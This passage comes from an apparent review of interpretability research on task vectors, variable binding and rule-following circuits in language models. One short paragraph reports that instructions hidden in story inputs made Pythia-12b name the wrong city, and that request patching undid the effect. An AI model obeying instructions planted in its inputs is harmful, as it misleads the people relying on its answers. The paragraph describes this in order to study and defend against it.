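When the prompt is a single word with no examples, adding the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, tends to make the model produce the word's opposite.

Todd and colleagues tested more than 40 tasks in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. On six representative tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, the vectors raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% with the vectors and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2%. These tests used only inputs that the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so the scores measure how much of that ability the vectors carry. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the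 text "When I think of the word X, it usually means", the antonym vector raised the share of continuations that contained the antonym of X from 0.3% to 67.7%.

The vector can't work just by shifting each word's representation by a fixed amount. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Raising the scores of likely answers doesn't fully explain the effect either. The vector for capital cities does favour "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when converted directly into token scores. But when Todd and colleagues built new vectors that matched the originals only on their 100 highest-scoring tokens, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals. Favouring likely answers may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals, but very little of it for antonyms. The vectors also have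 much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the injection do most of the computation that produces the answer.

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the whole residual-stream vector instead of the outputs of selected heads. They gave the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and took the vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. "Plum" was a dummy query, unrelated to the test word, so the vector carried no data about that word. They then ran the model on the test word alone, as in "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the copied one. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this method preserved about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, the models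 achieved only 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues write the process as f(x; θ), where θ is the task vector and f is the rest of the model's computation on the query x. This has the same form as I(p, x), with θ as the program. They also injected vectors into prompts whose examples showed a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the injected vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples picked the last item in a list but the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. Injecting a task vector therefore looks a lot like loading a program into a fixed executor, and it passes the swap test.

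*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also recovers function vectors in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B, but without the search over patched heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson and colleagues extended the extraction procedure from examples to other kinds of prompt, such as written instructions.

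### Moving a question from one story to another

To turn a word into its opposite, a model needs only that word from the prompt. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) studies tasks in which the model has to search a longer text. Each prompt has a context, such as a story, and a request, such as "What is the name of the main character?" The paper treats the request as a small database query that could apply to any story of the same type.

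Suppose prompt 1 asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and prompt 2 asks for the main character in a story set in Paris. Variengien and Winsor copy the residual stream at the last token from prompt 1 into the run on prompt 2, one layer at a time. In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 32 layers, the results depend on the layer:

| Where they copy the vector | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | The main character in the Paris story, as if nothing had changed |
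| Layers 15–16 | Paris |
| After layer 27 | Valencia |

The important result is the middle one, where the model answers the question from prompt 1 about the story in prompt 2, although neither prompt contains that combination. The last token's vector does not yet encode the request in earlier layers, and it already encodes the answer by the late layers.

The researchers tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks in six areas, including translation and computer code. In 98 of the 106 pairs of model and task where the model was reliable before the transplant, the transplanted request gave the right answer at least 70% of its usual probability. The transplant worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector represents the question's meaning rather than its position in the text.

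Request patching can also protect a model from instructions hidden in its input. When Variengien and Winsor inserted text into stories to make Pythia-12b name the wrong city, its accuracy fell to 15.5%. Copying in the request from a single human-checked prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%.

The division between a program and the machinery that runs it looks less clean at the level of individual attention heads. In Pythia-2.8b, different heads retrieved the answer on different inputs, and one helped retrieve the city only when the city was Cusco. A request may therefore activate many specialised mechanisms instead of one general retrieval routine. Variengien and Winsor examined only one model and one task in this detail, so other models and tasks may differ.

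### A rule that selects from a list

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general executor. The paper examines how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters finds, for instance, the fruit in a list of objects. Programmers call this operation a filter, which takes a list and a rule and returns the items that satisfy the rule.

In attention heads that researchers call filter heads, the query at the last token represents the rule ("is this a fruit?"), and each item's key represents the kind of thing it is. Comparing the query with the keys applies the rule, much as RASP's `select` does. When the researchers copied the query from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle, the heads attended to the fruit in the second prompt's list instead of the vehicle.

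For this task they identified 79 filter heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Swapping the queries of all 79 made the model favour the item that satisfied the transplanted rule in 86.3% of cases. The same heads, without any new search, also carried some other rules:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
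| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The transplanted rules also worked across languages and list formats. They worked 80% of the time even when the original list contained nothing that satisfied the rule, so the query was not simply carrying an answer. On examples the model had answered correctly, disabling the 79 heads reduced its accuracy to 22.5%, whereas disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

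All of this depends on the question coming after the list. When the question comes first, swapping the queries has almost no effect, because the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that match. Sen Sharma and colleagues confirmed this by transplanting the representation of a marked item from another prompt. The model then chose that item regardless of the question. The model also has ways of handling lists without filter heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the heads they had found for counting, counting accuracy was still 89.8%.

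### What one vector leaves out

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a task vector acts like a single example made by blending all the examples in the prompt. It derives a limit on task vectors from this idea using a simplified transformer, as part of a theory that treats attention as gradient descent inside the forward pass.

In the simplest case, n examples with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outputs y₁, …, yₙ combine into a matrix that the model applies to a new input:

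W = (y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ)/n

The prediction Wx is a weighted sum of the example outputs, with more weight on outputs whose inputs resemble x. A task vector replaces the examples with one blended input x\* and one blended output y\*, so the matrix becomes y\*x\*ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of y\*.

Some tasks pair items in both directions. Switching the case of a letter, for example, turns "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". To perform such a task, a rank-one matrix W must satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x for each pair x and y. Both outputs are multiples of y\*, so y = cx for some number c. Then Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, which equals x only if c is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore perform a two-way task only if each item is paired with itself or its negative.

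Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt and with a task vector in place of the examples.

| Task | One way: examples | One way: vector | Reverse: examples | Reverse: vector | Both ways: examples | Both ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
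| English to French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English to Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| English to Spanish | 92 | 88 | 89 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| "Go" to "going" | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| "Go" to "went" | 98 | 91 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
| "Go" to "gone" | 82 | 82 | 94 | 65 | 55 | 33 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | – | – | 100 | 98 |
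| Antonyms | – | – | – | – | 83 | 73 |

The clearest result is for switching case. With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter but could not determine its case. Several other rows are weaker evidence because the model also did poorly with examples in the prompt. Copying and antonyms work in both directions, which the theory allows if the model represents opposites roughly as negatives of each other.

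Taken literally, though, the rank-one account predicts failures that don't occur. A matrix whose outputs all lie along one line couldn't translate hundreds of English words into different French ones, yet the vector scored 84% on that task. The model's weights must supply the individual translations. The account's idea of a blended example still holds, since averaging "a → A" with "B → b" removes the information about which way to convert the letter. In Llama-13B prompts with four examples, placing a separate task vector at every arrow instead of only the last raised accuracy on two-way tasks slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

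Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show what a fixed vector omits at each attention head. Let w be the share of a head's attention that stays on the query and other text outside the examples. The head's output is exactly

u = wu′ + b,

where u′ is what the head would have produced if it could not read the examples and b is what it reads from them. The examples therefore weaken the head's ordinary output as well as adding something to it, and adding a fixed vector reproduces only the second effect. Xiong and colleagues recorded average values of w and b throughout the network and replayed them on prompts without examples. In four models and on eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning, this gave the best overall accuracy of the methods they compared. The places that mattered were few but differed from task to task, so a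 method that always reads the same location will miss some of them.

Examples also worked better than vectors on two language tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-J and Qwen3-4B to find the negating word in a sentence and to identify which part of the sentence it negates. When given vectors instead of examples, the models still found the negating word in about 90% (GPT-J) and 80% (Qwen) of the sentences they had handled correctly with ten examples, but they identified what it negates in only 0–50%.

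### When the task appears

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters build up their representation of a task intermittently, rather than steadily, as they read the examples. They used prompts that mark each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:", and tried to extract a task vector from each marker.

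For most tasks, only the vector taken from the colon immediately before the answer worked in another prompt. But once the model had read at least one full example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from all the markers. For most of the prompt, then, the activations only allow someone to tell the tasks apart, and a researcher who used only probes would wrongly conclude that the program was present throughout. On 12 of the 14 simple tasks, the vector worked better as the number of examples grew. The exceptions were counting colours and counting fruit in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in the prompt.

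Li and colleagues also tried prompts with longer answers, which required different operations on successive words, such as an antonym and then a translation. The vector from the colon carried only the first operation. Representations of later operations formed at the commas before the corresponding answers, but injecting those alone did not restore the full ability either. The model seems to prepare each operation shortly before using it, with the information spread over several tokens. Because Li and colleagues moved only one vector at one layer at a time, they could not test whether injecting several vectors together would carry the whole sequence.

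### Adding tasks together

If vectors are programs, combining them might produce new programs. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country", they calculated

last item + capital of first item − first item,

using the function vector for each task. For this list the right answer is Paris. In GPT-J the combined vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% for the model with ten examples in its prompt. The same recipe failed for the antonym of the last word (7%, against 25% with examples) and for its French translation (6%, against 45%).

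Rules in filter heads can be combined more simply, by adding their queries. Adding the queries for "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle" gave a rule that selected items of either kind, with a success rate of 65%. This makes sense because a head's score for an item is then the sum of its scores under the two rules, so an item that satisfies either rule scores higher.

In *AlgoTrace* (2025), Lippl, McGee and colleagues looked for vectors that correspond to steps in a longer piece of reasoning, which they call algorithmic primitives. They gave Microsoft's Phi-4 route-planning problems in which a traveller must visit several cities by a short route. They sorted the model's activations into 50 clusters, labelled each cluster by what the model was writing at the time, and extracted a vector for each using a method based on function vectors. Injecting the vector for "go to the nearest city next" raised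 the proportion of routes built that way to 56% above its baseline, and injecting the vector for "generate a route" raised the number of distinct routes by 144%. These are the largest effects across the layers and injection strengths they tried. The vectors' effects overlap, since the nearest-city vector also raised the number of distinct routes by 72%.

Vectors from simpler tasks were more selective. Lippl and colleagues extracted vectors for naming the first or last point on a path and injected them into Phi-4 just after it had written down a route. The first-point vector made the model mention the first city more often but had no detectable effect on mentions of the last city, and the last-point vector did the reverse. Adding a vector for finding the end of a path to one for comparing rewards let Llama-3-8B find the path end with the higher reward almost as well as it did with examples.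 This worked in some of the other models they tested but not in others.

Addition is a limited way to combine programs, however, because the order of the terms makes no difference. "Reverse the word, then remove the first letter" gives a different result from "remove the first letter, then reverse the word", but the sum of the two vectors is the same either way. The successful combinations avoid this problem by joining parts with separate roles, such as which item to pick and what to do with it. In Phi-4's route planning, the order of the steps comes from the text the model writes as it goes.

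Vector arithmetic can also work on weights. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) prepared small networks to learn related functions quickly, then trained copies on individual functions. For example, the function (2, 5) generates sequences that alternate between 2 and 5. Adding the weights of the networks for (1, 5) and (2, 6) and subtracting those for (2, 5) gave a network for (1, 6), with no training on that pair. The result shows that related fixed programs can have an orderly arrangement. It doesn't involve an interpreter, because each function has its own complete set of weights.

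### A pointer or a program

A vector that makes a model perform a task could be either a pointer, which picks out a routine already in the weights, or a program, which specifies behaviour that the weights don't already contain. Todd and colleagues favour something close to the first view. They compare function vectors to the references that let ordinary programs call their own functions, and describe the vector as triggering a procedure that the model carries out.

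Both readings predict that transplants will succeed, so successful transplants don't show which reading is right. The vector for capital cities is more informative because it also works for countries that were not in the examples it came from, which means the capitals themselves must be in the weights. The same is true of translation. For tasks like these, the vector only has to indicate which relation to use, and a model with a menu of fixed programs would pass the same tests.

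Filter heads are harder to describe as a menu of fixed options, because the same 79 heads apply rules about objects and professions, and the sum of two rules works as a third. The query acts like an argument passed to a general function. But the function always selects items, and it can use only the properties that the items' keys represent, which apparently do not include rhyme. The heads are therefore at most a small interpreter, with one instruction that accepts many rules.

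The two-way tasks are evidence that the pointer explanation is incomplete. If Llama-7B had a ready-made routine for switching case, a vector should be able to point to it as easily as to the routine for capitals. But the model switches case perfectly when the prompt contains examples and fails when it is given the vector instead. It may reuse the examples for each new letter. If so, the set of examples represents the program, and no single vector contains it. Counting and negation could work similarly.

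Most of these experiments use relations that are common in ordinary text, so they can't show whether a vector could specify a new task. A better test would use an invented rule, such as an arbitrary reordering of five symbols. If a vector extracted from examples of that rule made the model apply it correctly to new sequences, without the examples, the model could not be calling a routine it had learned for that rule in training. Researchers would still need to check whether the rule was a combination of a few familiar routines, though a mechanism that could assemble such combinations on demand would itself have one of the main features of an interpreter.

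## How models bind variables and apply rules from the prompt

An interpreter needs variables, because a rule such as "swap the two words" has to work for any two words. A variable is a name or slot that can hold different values, and binding means attaching a value to it. In a conventional computer, the name stands for a memory address, and one instruction can fetch whatever value is stored there. A network that couldn't bind variables would need separate machinery for every pair of words it might have to swap.

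Transformers have no built-in operation for binding variables, and critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks are unsuited to this sort of symbol manipulation. Induction heads provide a partial substitute. They rely on a record of the preceding token at each position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the part of the residual stream that holds this record to a variable in a classical program. That part may hold "cat" at one position and "sat" at the next, and the heads make the same comparison whatever the word is.

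### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on a task built around binding. Each program has 16 assignments and a last line that asks for the value of one variable. An assignment gives a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable. A shortened program looks like this:

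```
t = 5
m = t
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z refers to q, q refers to b, and b is 8. That chain has three steps, and the chains in the real programs have one to four. The lines for t and m are distractors. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy on new programs rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
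|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but has no method for choosing it |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Mostly gives the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The network's middle-phase shortcut would give 5 for the program above. The shortcut often worked because the program generator favoured long chains, and the number at the root of a long chain tends to be near the top of the program. In this phase the network got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on the first line and about 65% when it was on the second.

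To see how the trained network follows a chain, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the root, for example from 8 to 3, and ran both versions. They then copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from the changed run into the original, and checked whether the answer became 3. In the early layers, it did when they copied at the 8 in "b = 8". From about layer 6 onwards, the position where copying worked moved to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the last line. The number therefore moves down the chain, and each line gets it from the line it refers to. Information can't flow from later tokens to earlier ones, so the network must work out the value of q before it reaches the query.

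A few attention heads do most of this computation. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network uses a similar format for every link in the chain. In the 512-dimensional residual stream, Wu and colleagues also found 10 directions that encode a variable's value, a digit, and 26 that encode its name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. Names and values thus occupy different parts of the stream, and attention can use a name to find its value, which is why Wu and colleagues describe the stream as an addressable memory.

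The network kept one of its shortcuts, though. When the answer is on the first line, the first layers move the number directly from there to the end of the program. Copying the vector at the final colon in layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of these programs, even at the end of training. The chain-following mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the two disagree. Someone who studied only programs with the answer on the first line would have found a simple fixed procedure and missed the general one.

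The account is also incomplete for chains of four steps. The network answers these programs correctly too, but the patching traced the number only through the second step.

This network meets the tests for an interpreter, but it is a very small one. It runs programs it has never seen, and changing a line of the program changes the result. But it has only one kind of instruction, and it uses later layers for later steps in the chain, so it would not have enough layers for a chain with too many steps.

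### Binding in ordinary language models

Language models face the same problem when they are told that the jam is in box Z and the milk is in box C, and are then asked where the jam is. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found that large enough models in the Pythia and LLaMA families attach the same label, called a binding ID, to an item and its attribute. The model can then find the attribute by matching labels.

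*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) later distinguished three ways a model can find which box holds the jam. It can use position, taking the box from the first pair because the jam was in that pair. It can use the word itself, finding the pair that contains "jam" and taking the box from there. Or it can carry a pointer directly to the answer, "Z", which fails when a researcher copies the pointer into a text with no Z. Looking up the word is closest to what a programmer means by a variable. Position gives the same answer in most texts, but it isn't tied to the name.

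*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate subspaces for order and word identity in the vectors that attention heads compare, so both kinds of information are available to the same heads. Training affects which kind a model relies on. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text mainly used position, while versions also trained on images mainly matched content, even when tested on text.

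The heads involved also vary between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion parameters on prompts that named two people and their cities and then asked about one of the people. Pythia 1B ranked the right city first only 49% of the time, and removing one group of heads lowered this by 16 percentage points. The procedure that identified these heads did not work on the other two models. In one of those, OLMoE, the important heads attend to the previous token, and removing them lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. A description of binding in one small model may therefore not apply to another.

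### A rule over arbitrary words

Looking up a person's city requires binding but no new rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that requires both. The prompt contains two examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

lamp fish lamp / sock moon sock / corn boat

The missing word is "corn", since the third word always repeats the first. Yang and colleagues call this pattern ABA and contrast it with ABB, where the third word repeats the second. Psychologists have used the same patterns to study rule learning in infants. The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together was no help, yet Llama 3 70B got 95% of these problems right. Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads:

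1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third word of each example. They look back to the word it repeats and record where that word was ("same as the first"), and largely leave out which word it was.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect these records from the examples and predict the next one, which is again "same as the first".
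3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up the word in that slot of the unfinished example and find "corn".

The main evidence comes from pairs of prompts like this one:

| | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | lamp fish lamp | sock moon sock | corn boat | corn |
| Prompt 2 | fish lamp lamp | moon sock sock | boat corn | corn |

The two prompts have different rules but the same third words and the same answer. Yang and colleagues copied the output of the abstraction or induction heads from prompt 2 into prompt 1. This pushed the model towards "boat", which is wrong for both prompts. That is what one would expect if the copied vector means "same as the second", because "boat" is the second word of the unfinished example in prompt 1. A vector that only carried a word would not have pushed the model towards "boat". To test the retrieval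 heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words. Copying these heads' output then changed which word the model favoured, so by this stage the model has converted the slot back into a word.

When Yang and colleagues removed the most important heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to almost zero. They had to remove nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same result. However, the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about the particular words, so the variables are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about it.

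The induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all heads, scores for the two roles had a correlation of 0.82, while function-vector scores and ordinary induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13. For this task, a function vector seems to encode which slot to read, and later heads fetch whatever is in it. This is more flexible than pointing to a stored fact such as a capital city. Still, the model had only two rules to tell apart, so a fixed choice between "copy the first" and "copy the second" would be enough.

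Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces the same three stages in three model families and finds that they work before the model is accurate. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Wessel's companion paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, reports that copying the induction stage works even between prompts that have no tokens in common, which is good evidence that the model stores the rule separately from the words in the examples.

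### What makes training produce variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the same two patterns, with one example per prompt. They averaged the activations at the example's third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. They then subtracted one average from a new prompt's activations and added the other. The flip rate is how often this makes the network switch to the answer the other rule would give. A high rate means the network represents the rule in a form that works for any words.

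The flip rate depended strongly on how varied the training data were:

| What Li and Webb varied | Least varied | Flip rate | Most varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 200,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 10,000 words | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

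In the last row, "tied to one role" means each word appeared only as A or only as B during training. The network could then solve the task by remembering each word's role, and it scored almost perfectly on prompts of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

A network can become accurate long before it learns a general rule. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer network took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% by then. Li and Webb think it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut.

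A plain feed-forward network, which receives all the words at once, also reached a flip rate of 100% without attention. The flip rate therefore can't show that a network looks up variables the way Llama does. Li and Webb don't know how the feed-forward network reaches that rate.

Their transformers also reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages. They stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces and, depending on the rule, rotated them so that the right word was where the output layers read it. This is enough when there are only two rules. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need more varied rules, which would fit the idea that a general mechanism is useful only when there are many procedures to run.

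### A rule language compiled into a transformer

None of these experiments gives a complete account of how a transformer could apply a rule from its prompt. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues constructed one in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. Their network sees one example of a template and applies it to new material:

```
B C V D E  ->  D E V B C
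F G V J K L  ->
```

The answer is J K L V F G, because the template swaps the symbols before V with those after it. The slots can hold any number of symbols, so the network has to determine where each one begins and ends.

They wrote the solution in a language called PSL, in which a program is a list of rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and both refer to variables stored at each position, such as the symbol, the slot it belongs to and whether it comes first in that slot. One set of rules fills in these variables for the prompt. Another set writes the answer:

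- Continue a slot: find the place in the new material where the symbol just written is followed by another symbol in the same slot, and copy that next symbol. After J, this gives K.
- Start the next slot: if the slot is finished, check which slot comes next in the example's answer, and copy the first symbol of that slot from the new material. After L, this gives V, and after V it gives F.

The first of these is an induction head with an extra condition. A compiler turns each rule into one attention layer. As in Tracr, each variable has its own subspace. The match between query and key tests the condition, and the vector that attention retrieves carries out the action. The program for templates has 29 rules, so it needs 29 layers.

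The compiled network solved all 1,000 problems from each of four test sets, including ones with new symbols, longer slots and more slots. Smolensky and colleagues also trained three ordinary transformers on about 280,000 problems. They scored between 86% and almost 100% on familiar kinds of problem, 63–71% when slots had seven symbols, and 18–33% when there were seven slots. On symbols that had appeared in training only in simple copying exercises, they scored below 1%. The architecture can therefore support variables that accept any symbol, but this training didn't produce them.

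The same work shows how small the difference between a fixed program and an interpreter can be. Smolensky and colleagues compile a Turing machine in two ways. The first turns each of the machine's instructions into five layers, so a different machine needs different weights. The second puts the instructions in the prompt and runs a single block of five layers repeatedly. Only the rule that performs an instruction had to change. In the second version, it searches the prompt for the instruction that matches the machine's current state and symbol.

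Their transformer differs from a standard one in that each head reads from exactly one position, there are no feed-forward layers, and each new position starts with the whole final residual stream of the previous position. They state that they studied what such a network can compute, not what it can learn.

### Testing a condition and choosing a word

To apply a rule with a condition, a model must check whether the condition holds and then produce the matching output. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) examined whether language models have separate parts for these two steps. Each prompt states the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", gives eight examples and ends with a new number.

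Normally the condition and the answer change together, so a vector that carries "true" is hard to tell from one that carries "dog". Thavarasa and Sukumar separated them with four prompts, copying the residual stream at the last token from each of the other three into the base prompt. The numbers here are examples:

| Prompt | Rule | Number | Its own answer | Base answer if the copy carries a truth value | Base answer if the copy carries a word |
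|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Above 5: dog, otherwise cat | 7 | dog | – | – |
| Changed number | Above 5: dog, otherwise cat | 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Changed rule | Above 5: cat, otherwise dog | 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Both changed | Above 5: cat, otherwise dog | 3 | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the vector at layer 22 gave the pattern expected for a truth value. Copying from the changed-number prompt switched the answer essentially every time, and copying from the changed-rule prompt never did. At layer 23, copying from the changed-rule prompt switched the answer 99% of the time, and copying from the prompt with both changes never did, so the vector there carried the word.

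Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, and in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They translated the rule and the examples' labels but left the numbers and answer words unchanged. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, the truth-value stage met a standard they had set in advance. The exception was Qwen in Tamil, where the prompt with both changes switched the answer 57% of the time and the standard required 60%. Qwen in Tamil did meet the standard at a slightly earlier layer.

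The stage also appeared in Gemma 3 4B with three possible outputs, with two-word answers such as "snow leopard", and with the answers "block" and "allow", which are closer to the rules companies put in real prompts.

Another possible explanation is that the copied vector carries the number 3 instead of the value "false", and later layers compare it with 5, which would produce the same results in the table. Thavarasa and Sukumar give two reasons to doubt this. The digit's own position stops mattering by layer 20, and a single direction fitted to the truth value recovers 67% of the full effect, against 3% for a random direction. They acknowledge that a transplant between rules with different thresholds would distinguish the two explanations. For example, if the vector came from a prompt with the number 4 and a rule about numbers above 3, a copied truth value would be "true", but a copied number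 would give "false" when later layers compared it with 5.

The evidence that one mechanism handles different conditions is also weaker than the main result. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested thresholds of 3, 5 and 7, membership of a set, and whether a letter is a vowel. For all five, there was a stage in the middle layers where copying switched the answer. But they changed only the input in these tests, so the truth value and the answer word changed together. They also did not copy a truth value from one kind of condition to another.

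For the second job, choosing the word, they looked for a direction in the residual stream that means "give the other answer". In each model, they found one that switched "dog" and "cat" every time on new prompts but switched "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, the direction learned in English also worked 97–100% of the time in Tamil and Chinese, where the answer words were still "dog" and "cat". The direction therefore depends on the answer words, not on the language of the rule.

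Training on two pairs at once, "dog/cat" and "block/allow", produced a direction that worked for both pairs but still failed on "fox/owl". It worked up to 46% of the time on "flag/approve", which is similar in meaning to "block/allow". If Thavarasa and Sukumar had tested only the words they trained on, they would have reported a general routing mechanism in all three models.

Part of carrying out a rule appears to be general, since the truth-value stage is much the same across languages and answer words. Thavarasa and Sukumar found the choice of a word only in forms tied to particular tokens, but the models also follow the rule correctly with "fox" and "owl", so something in them must select those words. It could be a lookup like the one the retrieval heads perform in Llama. A lookup outputs the word it finds, so a direction fitted to that output would be specific to that word even if the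 lookup worked for any word. Thavarasa and Sukumar searched for directions where the answer word first appears, and they note that other locations and non-linear methods remain untested.

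## Repeated layers: does each pass carry out a step?

The small network that follows chains of assignments would run out of layers on a long enough chain. An interpreter avoids this problem by using the same machinery for every instruction, as the hand-built looped computer does. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so an operation learned in layer 5 is not available in layer 20 unless training puts another copy there. A looped transformer applies the same block F on every pass, so h_(t+1) = F(h_t), where h_t is the activations after pass t. Anything F can do on one pass it can do again on the next.

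In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 40,000 invented facts, each linking two entities by one of 200 relations, and on questions that chain two facts, like "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". They never used 5% of the facts in the two-step training questions. An ordinary eight-layer network never learned to chain those facts, however long it trained. It could often find the middle entity, but its later layers did not contain the fact it needed next. A four-layer block run twice did learn to chain them.

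Reusing layers makes step-by-step computation possible but does not guarantee it. A looped network could finish everything in its first pass, or spread its work over the passes as an ordinary deep network does over its layers. To find out whether each pass carries out a step, researchers need a task in which they know every intermediate result.

### Following a list of links

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a task of this kind. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a circle of 16 numbered nodes, then gives a starting node and a number of hops, H, from 1 to 15. If the list contains 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, then four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. The training text did not include the intermediate steps.

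The main comparison is between a looped network, which runs a block of four layers eight times, and an ordinary network of 32 different layers. Both apply 32 layers to the input, but the looped network has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one has 25.7 million. The table shows how many of five training runs reached at least 80% accuracy at every number of hops. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update.

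| Training conditions | Looped | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, with middle layers also trained to predict the text | – | 2 of 5 |

An ordinary network can therefore solve the task, but training succeeds under a wider range of conditions when the layers repeat. Running a 16-layer block only twice never worked at the highest learning rate, so the number of repetitions matters as well as the total depth. The results for a circle of 32 nodes are much weaker. One of three looped networks reached six hops, and no other network, looped or ordinary, got past one hop.

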